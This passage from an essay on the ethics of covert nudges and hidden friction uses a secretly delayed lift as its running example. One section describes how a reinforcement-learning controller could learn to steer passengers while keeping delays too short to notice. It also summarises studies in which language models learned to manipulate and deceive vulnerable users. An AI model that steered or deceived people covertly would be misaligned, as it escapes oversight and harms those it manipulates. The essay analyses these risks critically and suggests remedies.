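If hiding the reason has little effect on whether people take the stairs, its main effect may be on whether they object to the delay. A tenant who knows about the policy can argue that it saves too little to be worth the trouble, ask for normal doors at lunchtime, request an exemption for a colleague on crutches or raise the matter when the lease comes up for renewal. A tenant who blames an old motor can only report a fault, and the technician will find nothing wrong. The trickery account fits this effect of the silent delay well, because the tenant's choice to put up with it rests largely on a false belief.

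This is the best explanation of what is wrong with hiding the policy, but it needs some adjustment. Many passengers will never notice the delay, so they will have no belief about it, but they still lose the chance to object. The loss must therefore come from not knowing about the policy, and a false belief is only one form of not knowing. The chance to object is also worth little if the owner ignores every complaint. Even if a notice on the wall disclosed the policy, a colleague who can't take the stairs would still lose time every day, so honesty would not make the delay fair to that person.

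A critic might also point out that businesses often make people wait without explaining why. A supermarket that employs too few cashiers, for example, doesn't put up a sign about its wage bill. But it isn't using the queue to steer shoppers. Shoppers who blamed a staff shortage would be in the same position as the lift's passengers only if the managers had closed tills to push them towards the self-checkout machines.

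Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions for reasons one accepts. In their view, even a kind manipulator who secretly gets someone to exercise harms that person, who no longer understands their own behaviour. This argument applies only weakly to friction. Passengers who take the stairs because the lift is slow can explain why they did so, even if they can't explain why the lift is slow. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue more broadly that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it by testing.

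The landlord may have wronged the tenants even if nobody's autonomy has suffered. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. Tenants who pay for a working lift arguably have a right to one that the landlord is not deliberately running badly, and a hidden delay infringes that right in a way they can't detect. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, which would also count against the landlord, who owes tenants more candour than a stranger does. Applying either view requires showing what the tenants are entitled to, but it doesn't require agreeing on a definition of manipulation first.

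Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common view is that strong enough reasons can outweigh the presumption against it, as when someone tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even then, an honest method would be better if it worked. The lift's owner can't yet claim that no honest method would work, because Van Houten and colleagues never tested an announced delay.

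### How a controller could learn to hold the doors

So far the owner has chosen the delay. An AI controller could arrive at the same policy without anyone choosing it, if its designers used reinforcement learning. In this method a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward after each one and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought the most reward. A simplified version for the lift needs only a few symbols:

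- sₜ is the situation on day t, including dₜ, the number of lift journeys people make that day.
- aₜ is the number of seconds the doors stay open beyond what safety requires.
- rₜ = −c·dₜ is the reward, where c is the energy used per journey. Less energy means a higher reward.
- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the transition, which gives the probability of each situation tomorrow after today's situation and action.

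The program searches for the rule for choosing aₜ that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The reward has no term for stairs, patience or secrecy. Passengers affect it through the transition, because what they do tomorrow depends partly on how long they waited today. Suppose that people normally make 1,000 journeys a day at 0.05 kilowatt-hours each, for a reward of −50. Early in training, the program tries long holds roughly at random. After a day of five-second holds, some people on the lower floors take the stairs, journeys fall to 900 and the reward rises to −45. This improvement reinforces the long hold, so the program uses it more often. The program can learn this without representing the passengers as people or distinguishing a journey nobody wanted from one somebody gave up.

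The reward also leaves out passengers' extra waiting time. With these invented figures, five extra seconds on each of 900 journeys add up to 75 minutes of waiting a day, to save five kilowatt-hours, or roughly a dollar's worth of electricity. The designers could subtract a penalty for waiting, so that rₜ = −c·dₜ − λwₜ, where wₜ is the total extra waiting time and λ is the weight they give it. The original design is equivalent to setting λ to zero.

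Secrecy can develop in a similar way. If people complain about eight-second holds and the building manager resets the system, the number of journeys rises again and the reward falls. If nobody complains about four-second holds, the savings continue. Over time the program will settle on delays just too short for people to notice, although nobody has told it to hide anything.

Setting γ to zero, so that only today's reward counts, would remove the program's incentive to steer passengers in this simple version, because today's hold affects only tomorrow's journeys. In a real building, some passengers would give up and walk within the hour, so the saving would still count towards that day's reward.

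Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), mainly using the example of content recommendation. A recommender can change its users' tastes or drive some users away, and it may score better with the changed audience. In simulations, they found that even learners intended to optimize only immediate results could start exploiting this effect when an outer training process kept selecting the best performers. They tested moving learners between environments so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. For lifts, that would mean rotating controllers between buildings so that a controller that had driven people to the stairs would not benefit from the reduced traffic, though this wouldn't help with passengers who give up on the spot.

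Influence can also change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what an AI system should aim for when its actions alter the preferences by which people judge it. They compared eight possible aims and found that each either permitted influence people might not want or made the system too cautious. The lift raises the same problem on a small scale. An employee who resented the stairs in January may enjoy them by June, and whether the controller served that employee well depends on which preferences count.

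In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the clearest demonstration with language models, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users who would reward this. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that a system can learn to treat a susceptible minority differently without being instructed to, though it doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. Such behaviour would be hard to find by testing the system on a few typical users. A lift controller with badge data could similarly learn to use long holds only on the people who give up.

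Newer work with real people mostly studies incentives that researchers have written into a model's instructions. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as selling something, or meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four existing methods for spotting manipulative tactics did not predict how far people's beliefs moved.

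That makes it harder to catch learned steering by looking for recognisable tricks. Shen and colleagues did not test whether a model would learn such an incentive by itself, but they mention a 2025 study by Contro and colleagues in which chatbots often became manipulative even under seemingly harmless instructions.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. At first that seems to mean the learned delay was not manipulation, since the owner wanted lower bills, the engineers wanted a working product and the controller has no intentions of the human kind. Nobody would have manipulated the tenants, even though the delay steered them exactly as a scheming owner would have.

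The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a program can manipulate people without intending to, for example by testing versions of a website and keeping whichever changes behaviour most. One could say that manipulation never requires an intention, or that such programs don't manipulate. Some philosophers take a position in between, calling the result "manipulation-like" or saying that technologies manipulate in a looser sense. These labels avoid attributing a mind to the software, but leave it unclear whether anyone has done something wrong.

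Human cases suggest that manipulation may not require a conscious intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by wanting another person to do something and being reckless about how to bring it about, without being aware of having that intention. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. On Manne's telling, she manipulates them without consciously meaning to. A design team that rewards a controller only for saving energy and never checks how it does so could meet Baron's description, because the team wants fewer trips and is reckless about the means.

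Klenk's account requires even less, because it focuses on indifference to whether the method shows people their reasons. He suggests that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, since most of them could not grasp what a reason is. That is no longer convincing for language models, which can explain the reasons for taking the stairs, but it still holds for a controller whose only output is a door time. However, his definition also requires an aim, and it is debatable whether a program that has drifted towards longer holds is aiming at anything. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a way around this with a criterion of non-accidental influence, which does not require intention. The learned delay meets this criterion, since the program keeps it because fewer people took the lift after it.

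Whichever account is right, the steering is unlikely to stay unintended, because someone will eventually look at the logs and see that the doors stay open longest where people give up soonest. If the owner then keeps the setting because it lowers the bills, the delay becomes the owner's intended policy. The difference between a chosen delay and a learned one therefore matters most before anyone has looked, which gives operators a reason not to look. Under a recklessness standard, operators lose that reason because they are still responsible if they avoid finding out.

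### Who has to answer for it

Responsibility for a delay is harder to assign when many people contributed to it. A manufacturer sets the range of door times, a software company writes the reward, the owner picks the energy target, and a building manager reads the monthly bill. Each can say the delay was somebody else's decision. Susser takes up this "problem of many hands" and argues that working in a large team doesn't absolve its members, although it may explain why none of them thinks about the ethics. He relies on the political theorist Robert Goodin's principle that people whose actions put someone else's interests at risk have a special responsibility to protect those interests. By this principle, everyone who can change how the lift's doors operate has a responsibility to the tenants who depend on it.

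The principle doesn't say how to divide the responsibility, but control is a reasonable guide. In their workshop report on AI agents, Jenkins and colleagues say that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and procedures for dealing with problems. In the office building, different people may hold these. The manager can switch the controller off but doesn't know about the holds. The software company could find the pattern in its data but has no authority over the building and may never have met a tenant.

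The software company is best placed to prevent a learned delay, because it decides what the reward leaves out. Given the published work on learned influence, it can't reasonably call the result unforeseeable. It could cap the extra hold, penalize waiting time in the reward or report any setting that cuts demand. The building's owner can't be expected to understand reinforcement learning, but an owner who benefits from fewer trips can be expected to ask why they fell. Susser wants those who deploy such systems to be open about their use, purpose and mechanism, and to show that the systems serve users' interests. An owner should not sign a contract that denies access to the door logs, because without them the owner could do neither.

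## Is steering acceptable if it could be defended in public?

Suppose the building's owner has seen the delay in the door logs and is deciding whether to keep it. A popular suggestion is to ask whether the owner could explain the delay to the tenants and defend it. Philosophers call this a publicity test. It is attractive because people can apply it without first agreeing on what manipulation is. But several different tests share the name, and the slow doors easily pass some and fail others.

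### From Kant to the nudge

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of this test in an appendix to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "I will slow a service whenever that saves me money". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) notes that the test applies to the principle, not to the particular act or the person's real motive, and that a principle that passes may still be unjust for another reason.

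Kant described two signs that a principle is incompatible with publicity: announcing it would defeat its purpose, or announcing it would turn everybody against it because it threatens everybody with injustice. The two signs don't always occur together. Police who announce the date of a raid on the local mafia will find nobody there, yet few people would call the raid unjust. Kant noted that a ruler with irresistible power can safely announce that he will put rebels to death, since the announcement won't stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if self-defeat is the test, the stronger a despot is, the more of his principles pass.

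This is a serious weakness for infrastructure. When tenants have no other lifts, the owner can announce the delay and lose little except goodwill, because the doors still make people wait. A policy can therefore survive being announced merely because the people who dislike it have no alternative. Universal opposition is a better sign of injustice, but according to the encyclopedia, Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public rather than real tenants. In the office building, the owner would be the one imagining what such a public would think.

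John Rawls revived the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which sought principles to govern a whole society. In what he called a well-ordered society, all citizens accept the same principles of justice and know that the others accept them too. Brad Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) describes a related requirement on moral rules in general. A moral rule must be suitable for people to know, acknowledge openly, teach, and use to justify their behaviour to one another. Rawls traced this requirement back through Kurt Baier to Kant.

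Thaler and Sunstein borrowed Rawls's "publicity principle" for *Nudge* but weakened it. Their version forbids a government to choose any policy that it couldn't, or wouldn't, justify openly to the people it governs. According to Hansen and Jespersen, they argued that a government with an indefensible policy risks embarrassment if the policy comes out, and that it wrongs citizens by treating them as tools, much as a liar does. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the principle to private organisations as well. Citizens in Rawls's well-ordered society actually know the principles they live under, but Thaler and Sunstein's version would let a government tell them nothing, as long as it was ready to defend itself if the matter came up.

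### Being able to explain and actually explaining

Philosophers who ask for nudges to be "transparent" often mean different things. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes four meanings, which are easy to apply to the lift.

| Kind of transparency | What it requires | The lift |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The steerer could defend the policy in public, or would be willing to | The owner has an explanation ready |
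| Actual disclosure | The steerer has told the public, or the people affected | The owner has explained the delay in the tenants' handbook |
| Hypothetical awareness | The people affected could easily find out | A passenger could work out why the doors are slow |
| Actual awareness | The people affected know | The passenger knows why the doors are slow |

Thaler and Sunstein's principle requires an owner to be willing and able to defend steering in public, but not to disclose it. An owner can meet it by preparing a good explanation and never giving it to anyone. As De Marco and Douglas note, willingness to defend a policy has little or no effect on what the people affected can find out.

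The owner also has to imagine the tenants' objections and judge how good they are. A healthy owner in a hurry to cut bills may not think of the colleague on crutches. The same policy sounds harmless when described as "We manage our lifts to save energy" but not as "We keep people waiting until they give up". Willingness to defend a policy also depends on character, since a shameless owner will defend one that would embarrass a more decent owner. Tenants can't correct any of these judgements, because nobody has told them about the policy. If a controller has learned the delay by itself, even the owner may not know there is anything to defend until somebody reads the logs.

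For reasons like these, Hausman and Welch insisted that governments actually inform people of attempts to shape their choices, even if this makes the attempts less effective. Sunstein later moved in the same direction, writing that governments should, where feasible, open nudges to public scrutiny in advance, often by publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. The legal philosopher David Luban defends disclosure on practical grounds. He argues that the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make it likely that those policies will face it.

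Luban also distinguishes degrees of publicity. Everyone may know about a policy, everyone may know that the others know, or people may be actively debating it. A tenant who wants to object to the slow doors but has only read about them in a handbook may think nobody else minds. If the owner explains the policy at a tenants' meeting, that tenant can see who else is annoyed, and a joint complaint becomes much easier.

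Telling tenants about the delay in the lift doors lets them contest it. This is a better reason for disclosure than the common argument that people can't resist an influence they don't know about. De Marco and Douglas reject that argument, and the lift example supports them, because a passenger who would rather ride can wait for the doors to close without knowing why they are slow.

### What a watchful person could find out

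Telling people about a policy in general terms may not be enough. Bovens thought that a government could not make subliminal images acceptable just by admitting that it used them. Thaler and Sunstein similarly objected to subliminal advertising even when the advertiser disclosed it in advance, because nobody can see or monitor such an influence. Their objection to a practice that an advertiser could openly announce suggests that their own publicity principle did not capture everything they cared about.

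Announcing each instance would be the natural remedy, but Bovens worries that nudges "work best in the dark", and Ivanković and Engelen mention that some influences are impossible to announce as they happen and that a notice beside every nudge would be absurd. Nobody expects the state to remind people of every law at the moment it applies to them. Bovens's weaker requirement of detectability is that a watchful person could notice the nudge and blow the whistle if the government is overstepping its mandate. He welcomes watchdogs with sophisticated equipment, but thinks it important that ordinary people can also decide to become watchful and unmask a manipulation for themselves.

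Ivanković and Engelen consider how watchful this person must be. If ordinary attention has to be enough, the requirement excludes almost every nudge that people don't expect, including useful ones. If everyone has to become an expert, the training would be exhausting and might not work, since even careful thinkers are swayed by how a choice is worded. Leaving the task to a few experts would make everyone else dependent on them. Ivanković and Engelen prefer a society in which people don't have to notice every nudge but can look into the ones they dislike. This requires some education about how nudges work, democratic approval of them, and a public register of the techniques in use.

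Lift passengers would benefit more from a register than from being watchful, because watching the doors doesn't show why they are slow. An entry could state the floors and hours affected, the longest extra time the doors are held, and the purpose. An occupant could then time the doors and compare the results with the entry. If the controller keeps changing its settings, the owner could still publish the maximum hold and what the controller is rewarded for, and let someone check the logs against both.

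Publishing a policy does not guarantee that people will examine it. Adam Hill tested whether nudges receive the careful public scrutiny that their defenders expect. In three sets of experiments published in 2018, even entirely visible nudges attracted less scrutiny than comparable legal requirements. Hill's participants were answering a researcher's questions, so we can't infer from the result how tenants would react to a delay that irritates them every morning. But hidden friction is harder to scrutinize than the nudges in his experiments, which people could see. If an operator publishes a policy and hears no complaints, that is weak evidence that people approve. It would be safer to give somebody, such as a tenants' association, the job of reading and questioning the register.

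### Different nudges, different duties

Hansen and Jespersen argue that passing Thaler and Sunstein's version of Rawls's test is not enough to make a nudge acceptable. A government that is merely ready to defend its policy can still be paternalistic, and citizens may never get a chance to disagree. But Hansen and Jespersen think forbidding every influence that people can't see would be too strict. A canteen manager has to buy plates of some size. Once the manager learns that people eat less from small plates, choosing small plates for that reason would break a rule against invisible influence, but ignoring the fact would neglect the customers' health.

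They conclude that a steerer's duties depend on the kind of nudge. Some nudges act on automatic behaviour, such as filling a plate and finishing it, while others influence a deliberate choice. They call a nudge transparent if the person can reasonably be expected to recognise its purpose and means from the nudge itself. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of nudge.

| Kind of nudge | Example | What Hansen and Jespersen require |
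|---|---|---|
| Transparent, influences deliberate choice | Painted footprints leading to the stairs | Little more than responsibility for the mild disturbance |
| Transparent, acts on automatic behaviour | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Readiness to defend it publicly, and an easy way to complain |
| Not transparent, acts on automatic behaviour | Smaller plates in a canteen | Active disclosure of purpose and means, and if possible general consent |
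| Not transparent, influences deliberate choice | Describing a treatment's risks so that patients pick it | Consent from each person each time, with a possible exception for enforcing important laws |

In this scheme, the publicity principle suits only nudges that are transparent and automatic. Road planners in Philadelphia tried one by putting illusions of speed bumps on a half-mile stretch of road. Within a month the average speed fell from 38 miles per hour to 23, just under the limit. Drivers recognise the trick as soon as they pass over it, so they know whom to blame and what to complain about. The planners remain responsible for side effects, such as drivers learning to ignore real speed bumps.

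Hansen and Jespersen's canteen example is closer to the lift. An employer who wants staff to eat less introduces smaller plates, changes the glasses and rearranges the food. Hansen and Jespersen think the employer should actively tell staff what has changed and why, though they admit this may seem like overkill. Employees who notice that they have started snacking between meals can then connect the snacks with the plates and raise this with the employer. Similarly, people who keep arriving late for meetings on the eighth floor could connect their lateness with the lift doors if they knew about the delay.

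The slow doors would need at least as much disclosure as the plates, because people can't recognise the purpose of either. If the delay works by irritating passengers into walking, it resembles the plates. If passengers compare the times and decide to walk, it influences a deliberate choice, and Hansen and Jespersen's strictest requirement would apply. They are strict about such cases because we usually hold people responsible for choices they have thought about, so a hidden influence can leave them with the blame for someone else's plan. A long enough delay is not a nudge by their definition, since it makes the lift appreciably slower. But a delay that burdens people can hardly require less openness than the plates do.

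Asking for individual consent is feasible in some settings. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in Britain in advance whether they agreed to a nudge. They point out that telling people about an influence differs from getting their consent, because a minority may still object and feel manipulated. The operator of an online form can treat people who refuse differently, but a lift operator cannot easily exempt one passenger from a door delay, because everyone in the car waits for the same doors. Requiring individual consent for shared infrastructure would therefore often give each person a veto over the whole service, so operators would need some form of collective consent instead.

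### The case for keeping the rule secret

Everyone discussed so far thinks that secrecy counts against a policy, but the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce overall, and he thought publicity could change an act's consequences.

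Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy, since both would be disastrous if everyone practised them. It is safe to say publicly that celibacy is permissible, because most people want to marry anyway. But if everyone learned that it was acceptable to lie when doing so would do good, the general feeling against lying would fade and people would lie more. A utilitarian might therefore tell a useful lie while supporting a public rule against lying. Sidgwick also concluded that people should keep fairly quiet about the idea that secrecy can make an act right.

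The lift's owner could use the same reasoning. A delay of a few seconds in one building does little harm and saves some electricity. If every landlord heard that hidden delays were acceptable, lifts everywhere might slow down, and people would suspect every machine that made them wait. The owner would conclude that the delay should continue in secret. This argument works only while the practice stays rare, which is hard to ensure with AI. A manufacturer can install the same controller in thousands of buildings, and each copy may learn the same delay without any landlord hearing about it from another.

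Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended Sidgwick's view. According to Hooker, whose moral theory they were criticising, they accept that there are usually strong reasons for openness, so they are defending secrecy only as an exception. The best-known objection comes from Bernard Williams. He called this sort of theory "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because an enlightened few act on principles that they keep from the people they govern. Luban finds Sidgwick's version worse still, and calls it "conspiratorial utilitarianism", because the few also hide the fact that they are hiding something.

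A utilitarian could reply that an unflattering comparison with colonial governors doesn't prove that secrecy does harm. But the comparison does point to a practical problem, because people who act in secret have nobody to correct their calculations. An owner who looks only at the electricity bill could consider the slow doors a success for years, while the first tenant to hear about the policy would probably ask how much time passengers lose.

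Hooker objects that secrecy can separate whether an act is wrong from whether people should blame someone for it. If consequences decide everything, they also decide when people should blame and punish, so it could be right for the owner to slow the doors secretly and also right for the tenants to blame the owner for it. Hooker holds instead that right and wrong depend on rules suitable for public acceptance. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need not see a contradiction here, because the delay and the blame are separate acts with separate consequences. Yet their view would leave an owner who believes the delay is right with no justification to offer the tenants, and the owner and tenants may have to deal with each other for years.

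A more modest defence of secrecy keeps the details hidden but makes the rule public. When somebody requests a government document, an American agency may give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that the document exists because even admitting its existence would give away the secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this can pass Kant's test, since an agency could openly state the general rule. Under that rule, officials may withhold their reasons when they have a legitimate ground for refusing access and giving the reasons would defeat that ground. The public must be able to discuss which grounds are legitimate, and there must be checks on how officials use them.

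The police raid fits this pattern, since a police force can announce that it carries out surprise raids while keeping the dates secret. A building's owner could likewise tell tenants that security staff sometimes hold the lifts without warning, and let an outside auditor inspect the records. The energy delay is harder to defend this way, because the owner would have to show that explaining it would defeat its purpose, and passengers who know why a door is slow still have to wait for it.

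### Three policies for one lift

The tests are easier to compare when the technique stays the same and the purpose changes. Kelly's *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* starts with Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria director who can arrange food to make students better off, to increase profits or to sell the products of whichever supplier pays the biggest bribe. Research on how arrangement affects choice is equally useful for all three. Good aims can also conflict, as in Kelly's own example, where the director can put sea bass first because it is healthier for customers, or a local egg salad because it is better for the environment. Kelly argues that evidence about what influences people cannot settle which aim a steerer should have.

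The lift's owner might likewise slow some journeys for any of three reasons:

- **Saving energy.** The doors stay open longer so that more people take the stairs.
- **Favouring senior staff.** The controller answers calls from the directors' floor first, so everyone else waits longer.
- **Raising footfall.** The owner receives a share of a shop's takings and slows the lifts at lunchtime, because the stairs come out beside the shop.

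The results below are judgements about a hypothetical building, and a different lease or workforce could change them.

| Test | Saving energy | Favouring senior staff | Raising footfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would announcing the policy defeat it? | No | No | Probably not, unless people boycott the shop |
| Would fair-minded tenants reject it? | Probably not, if those who need the lift get an exemption | Yes, if the only reason is rank | Probably, unless they share the income |
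| Would the owner be willing to defend it? | Almost certainly | It depends on the owner | Perhaps not |
| Could a watchful passenger discover the purpose? | No | Possibly, by comparing waits on different floors | No, though some might suspect it |

All three policies could still work if they were announced, since passengers would still have to wait. This confirms that Kant's sign of self-defeat is of little use in judging a service that people cannot avoid. Asking what fair-minded tenants would accept is a better test because it takes into account who gains and who loses. The energy policy benefits more people than the others do, but it still mainly burdens people who can't use the stairs. Giving priority to senior staff might be reasonable if they were surgeons on call, but not if they just disliked waiting.

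The shop is the most awkward case for Thaler and Sunstein's principle. Many owners would be embarrassed to admit that they had slowed the lifts to sell sandwiches, so the test would rule the policy out for them. A bolder owner might be willing to defend it by saying that income from the shop keeps the rent down. The policy would then pass, although the tenants would be no better off than under an embarrassed owner. If the owner actually had to defend it at a meeting, tenants could at least ask to see how much rent they were saving.

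### Publicity does not confer authority

A good explanation can show that a policy is reasonable without showing that the person who imposed it was entitled to do so. Suppose an engineer who rents an office in the building gains access to the lift controller and adds the energy delay herself. She puts up a notice that accurately gives the delay's length, its purpose, the expected savings and her phone number for complaints, and most of the tenants find her reasons convincing. Her policy does as well on every publicity test as the same policy would if it came from the owner, but she had no right to change the doors.

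The owner has a better claim, because owning the building and signing the leases brings some authority over how the lifts run. Nobody expects tenants to vote on every maintenance setting. But permission to operate a lift does not obviously include permission to use it to change tenants' habits, let alone to send them past a shop. An organisation's authority over a setting also depends on its relationship to the people affected. A company that employs everyone in the building may be entitled to decide whose time is most valuable during working hours, but a landlord who lets the floors to ten firms has no right to rank their employees. The company that supplied the controller has the weakest claim, since the tenants have no agreement with it.

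Bovens's watchful citizen blows the whistle when a government oversteps its mandate, which assumes that the government has one. An elected council can point to a vote and laws that limit its powers. A private company that runs a network or a widely used AI model can usually point only to its terms of service and people's continued use of the product.

Continued use is weak evidence of consent when leaving is difficult. David Hume made this point about governments in his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, comparing their subjects to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man does not freely consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, because he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Office tenants are in a much better position, but moving a business is expensive, and a few seconds at the lift would rarely justify it. Their staying shows only that they would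 rather put up with the delay than move. An operator whose customers can't easily leave could therefore make the service much worse, explain exactly why, and lose almost none of them.

If tenants know about a five-second delay, can complain about it and can get the setting changed, most of them would probably ask for nothing more. As the stakes rise and leaving gets harder, as with a household's electricity or a city's roads, people need some say over the policy as well as an explanation of it. They could have that say through an elected body, a regulator that can order changes, or an agreement with an association that represents them.

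Collective approval has limits too. If ninety tenants who can climb the stairs outvote three who cannot, the delay will have a public justification and majority support. The three will still do most of the waiting, so they will need an exemption that the majority can't vote away.

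## Does steering still work when people are told about it?

An operator may accept that tenants deserve an explanation but hesitate to give one in case the steering stops working. Bovens shared this worry when he wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". He was concerned not only about cafeterias but also about Save More Tomorrow, a pension programme that lets employees commit in advance to saving more when their pay rises. He suspected that fewer would join if somebody explained the psychology behind it.

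In 2011, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, accepted the same trade-off. According to *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), the committee would have preferred governments to tell people about nudges directly, but it settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller openness might make the nudges less effective.

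The usual psychological reason for this worry is reactance, resistance to a felt loss of freedom. People who notice someone pushing them towards an option may refuse it just to show that they can. If reactance is strong, people warned about a nudge should resist it, and people who find out afterwards should try to undo its effect.

But a notice could also strengthen a nudge. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) says that defaults work in several ways, and that disclosure may affect each of them differently. A notice may prompt people who keep a default out of inertia to think and choose something else, but for people who treat the default as a recommendation, it may make the recommendation clearer. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

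### Telling people about a default

Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, and their average age was about 50. The paper reports both 758 and 1,027 participants. The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, with an answer already ticked for each. The researchers randomly assigned people to a form with the answers ticked either to accept the treatments in order to prolong life or to decline them in favour of comfort. Participants could change any answer or leave the decision to someone they trusted.

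Some participants read about the defaults before they started, and the rest learned about them only after finishing. Everyone then completed a second form with no boxes ticked in advance. The table shows the share of answers that favoured comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| Form | Comfort was the default | Prolonging life was the default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
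| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, after learning about the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still worked after a warning, as Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise, but its effect was more than 40% smaller. Among people who were warned, the effect was statistically significant when averaged across the five treatments, but individually only for dialysis.

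The warning's wording may explain some of the loss. Participants learned from it that others had received the opposite default, so nobody could take the ticked answers as advice. A hospital that ticked "comfort" because its doctors recommended it could say so, and Loewenstein and colleagues expect that such a default would keep more of its effect.

The warning also seems to have led more people to decide for themselves. About 28% of answers left the decision to someone else when people weren't warned, compared with about 22% when they were. That is an improvement for a document meant to record a patient's own wishes, even though the gap between the two defaults doesn't reflect it.

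People who learned about the default afterwards could easily have undone its influence, because they had to fill in the whole form again anyway, but most of the gap remained. The first form may have changed how they thought about the treatments, or they may have wanted to be consistent or not bothered to reconsider. Telling people afterwards may therefore leave much of the steering in place.

Neither the default nor the warning affected answers to a broader question about the goal of care. More than three quarters chose comfort over a longer life, whichever form they received. Apparently, the default didn't sway people who already had a firm view, even without a warning.

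Disclosure weakened steering more in an experiment on charitable giving. Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, gave about 1,100 people online an extra 50 cents, which they could keep or donate to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. For some participants, the researchers preselected the option to donate the full amount. Others saw the same default after a message explaining that organisations often use preselected choices to influence people and that the method has a large effect.

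With no nudge, 46.0% of people gave something. The default raised the share to 61.7%, but only to 50.1% when the message accompanied it, so the message removed about three quarters of the default's effect. The evidence for this drop is borderline. Gråd and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025, meaning that a drop at least this large would occur in 2.5% of such experiments if the message made no difference. That figure matches a test for a drop alone, and a test for a change in either direction would give about 5%.

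Gråd and colleagues also tried two nudges that are easier to recognise. They told some people that about 80% of participants donate in similar situations, and asked others what the morally right choice would be. With the first nudge, 50.0% of people donated without an added explanation and 55.4% with one. With the second, 54.4% donated without an explanation and 52.3% with one. Both differences could easily be due to chance, as could the effect of disclosure across all three nudges together. An explanation may matter less when people can already see what someone wants from them.

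Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the nudge had felt like an attempt to manipulate the answer. With the default, 51.2% of people said yes even without the explanation, and 56.5% said yes with it. Across the three nudges, people who felt manipulated gave about as often as people who had received no nudge, and the increase in donations came entirely from those who didn't feel manipulated. Perhaps people who object to a nudge can ignore it. But the question came after the decision, and donors may have preferred to think that giving was their own idea.

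### Combining the studies

Bruns and colleagues combined 23 publications with a total of 15,855 participants. Each publication compared a nudge that came with an explanatory message to the same kind of nudge without one. They contained 117 measured effects of disclosure, 55 on what people chose and 62 on their intentions and opinions. The review includes Gråd's experiment but not Loewenstein's.

To compare donations with food choices, the reviewers converted each result to a measure called Hedges' g:

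g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average outcome with disclosure, M₂ is the average without it, and s is the standard deviation. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A positive g means that the nudge worked better when it was disclosed. For choices, the average g was 0.12, which means that if half of people follow a secret nudge, about 56% would follow it if it were disclosed.

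So on average, disclosure seems to have helped a little. That result is fragile, as other estimates from the same review show.

| Estimate of disclosure's effect on choices | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 effects | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Corrected for small studies, using the standard error | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| Corrected for small studies, using the squared standard error | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
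| Corrected with a selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Preregistered tests only | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Field experiments only | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |

Less precise results in this literature tend to show larger benefits from disclosure, which can be a sign of publication bias. Two of the corrections for this bias fit a line to the results to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find, and both estimates are close to zero.

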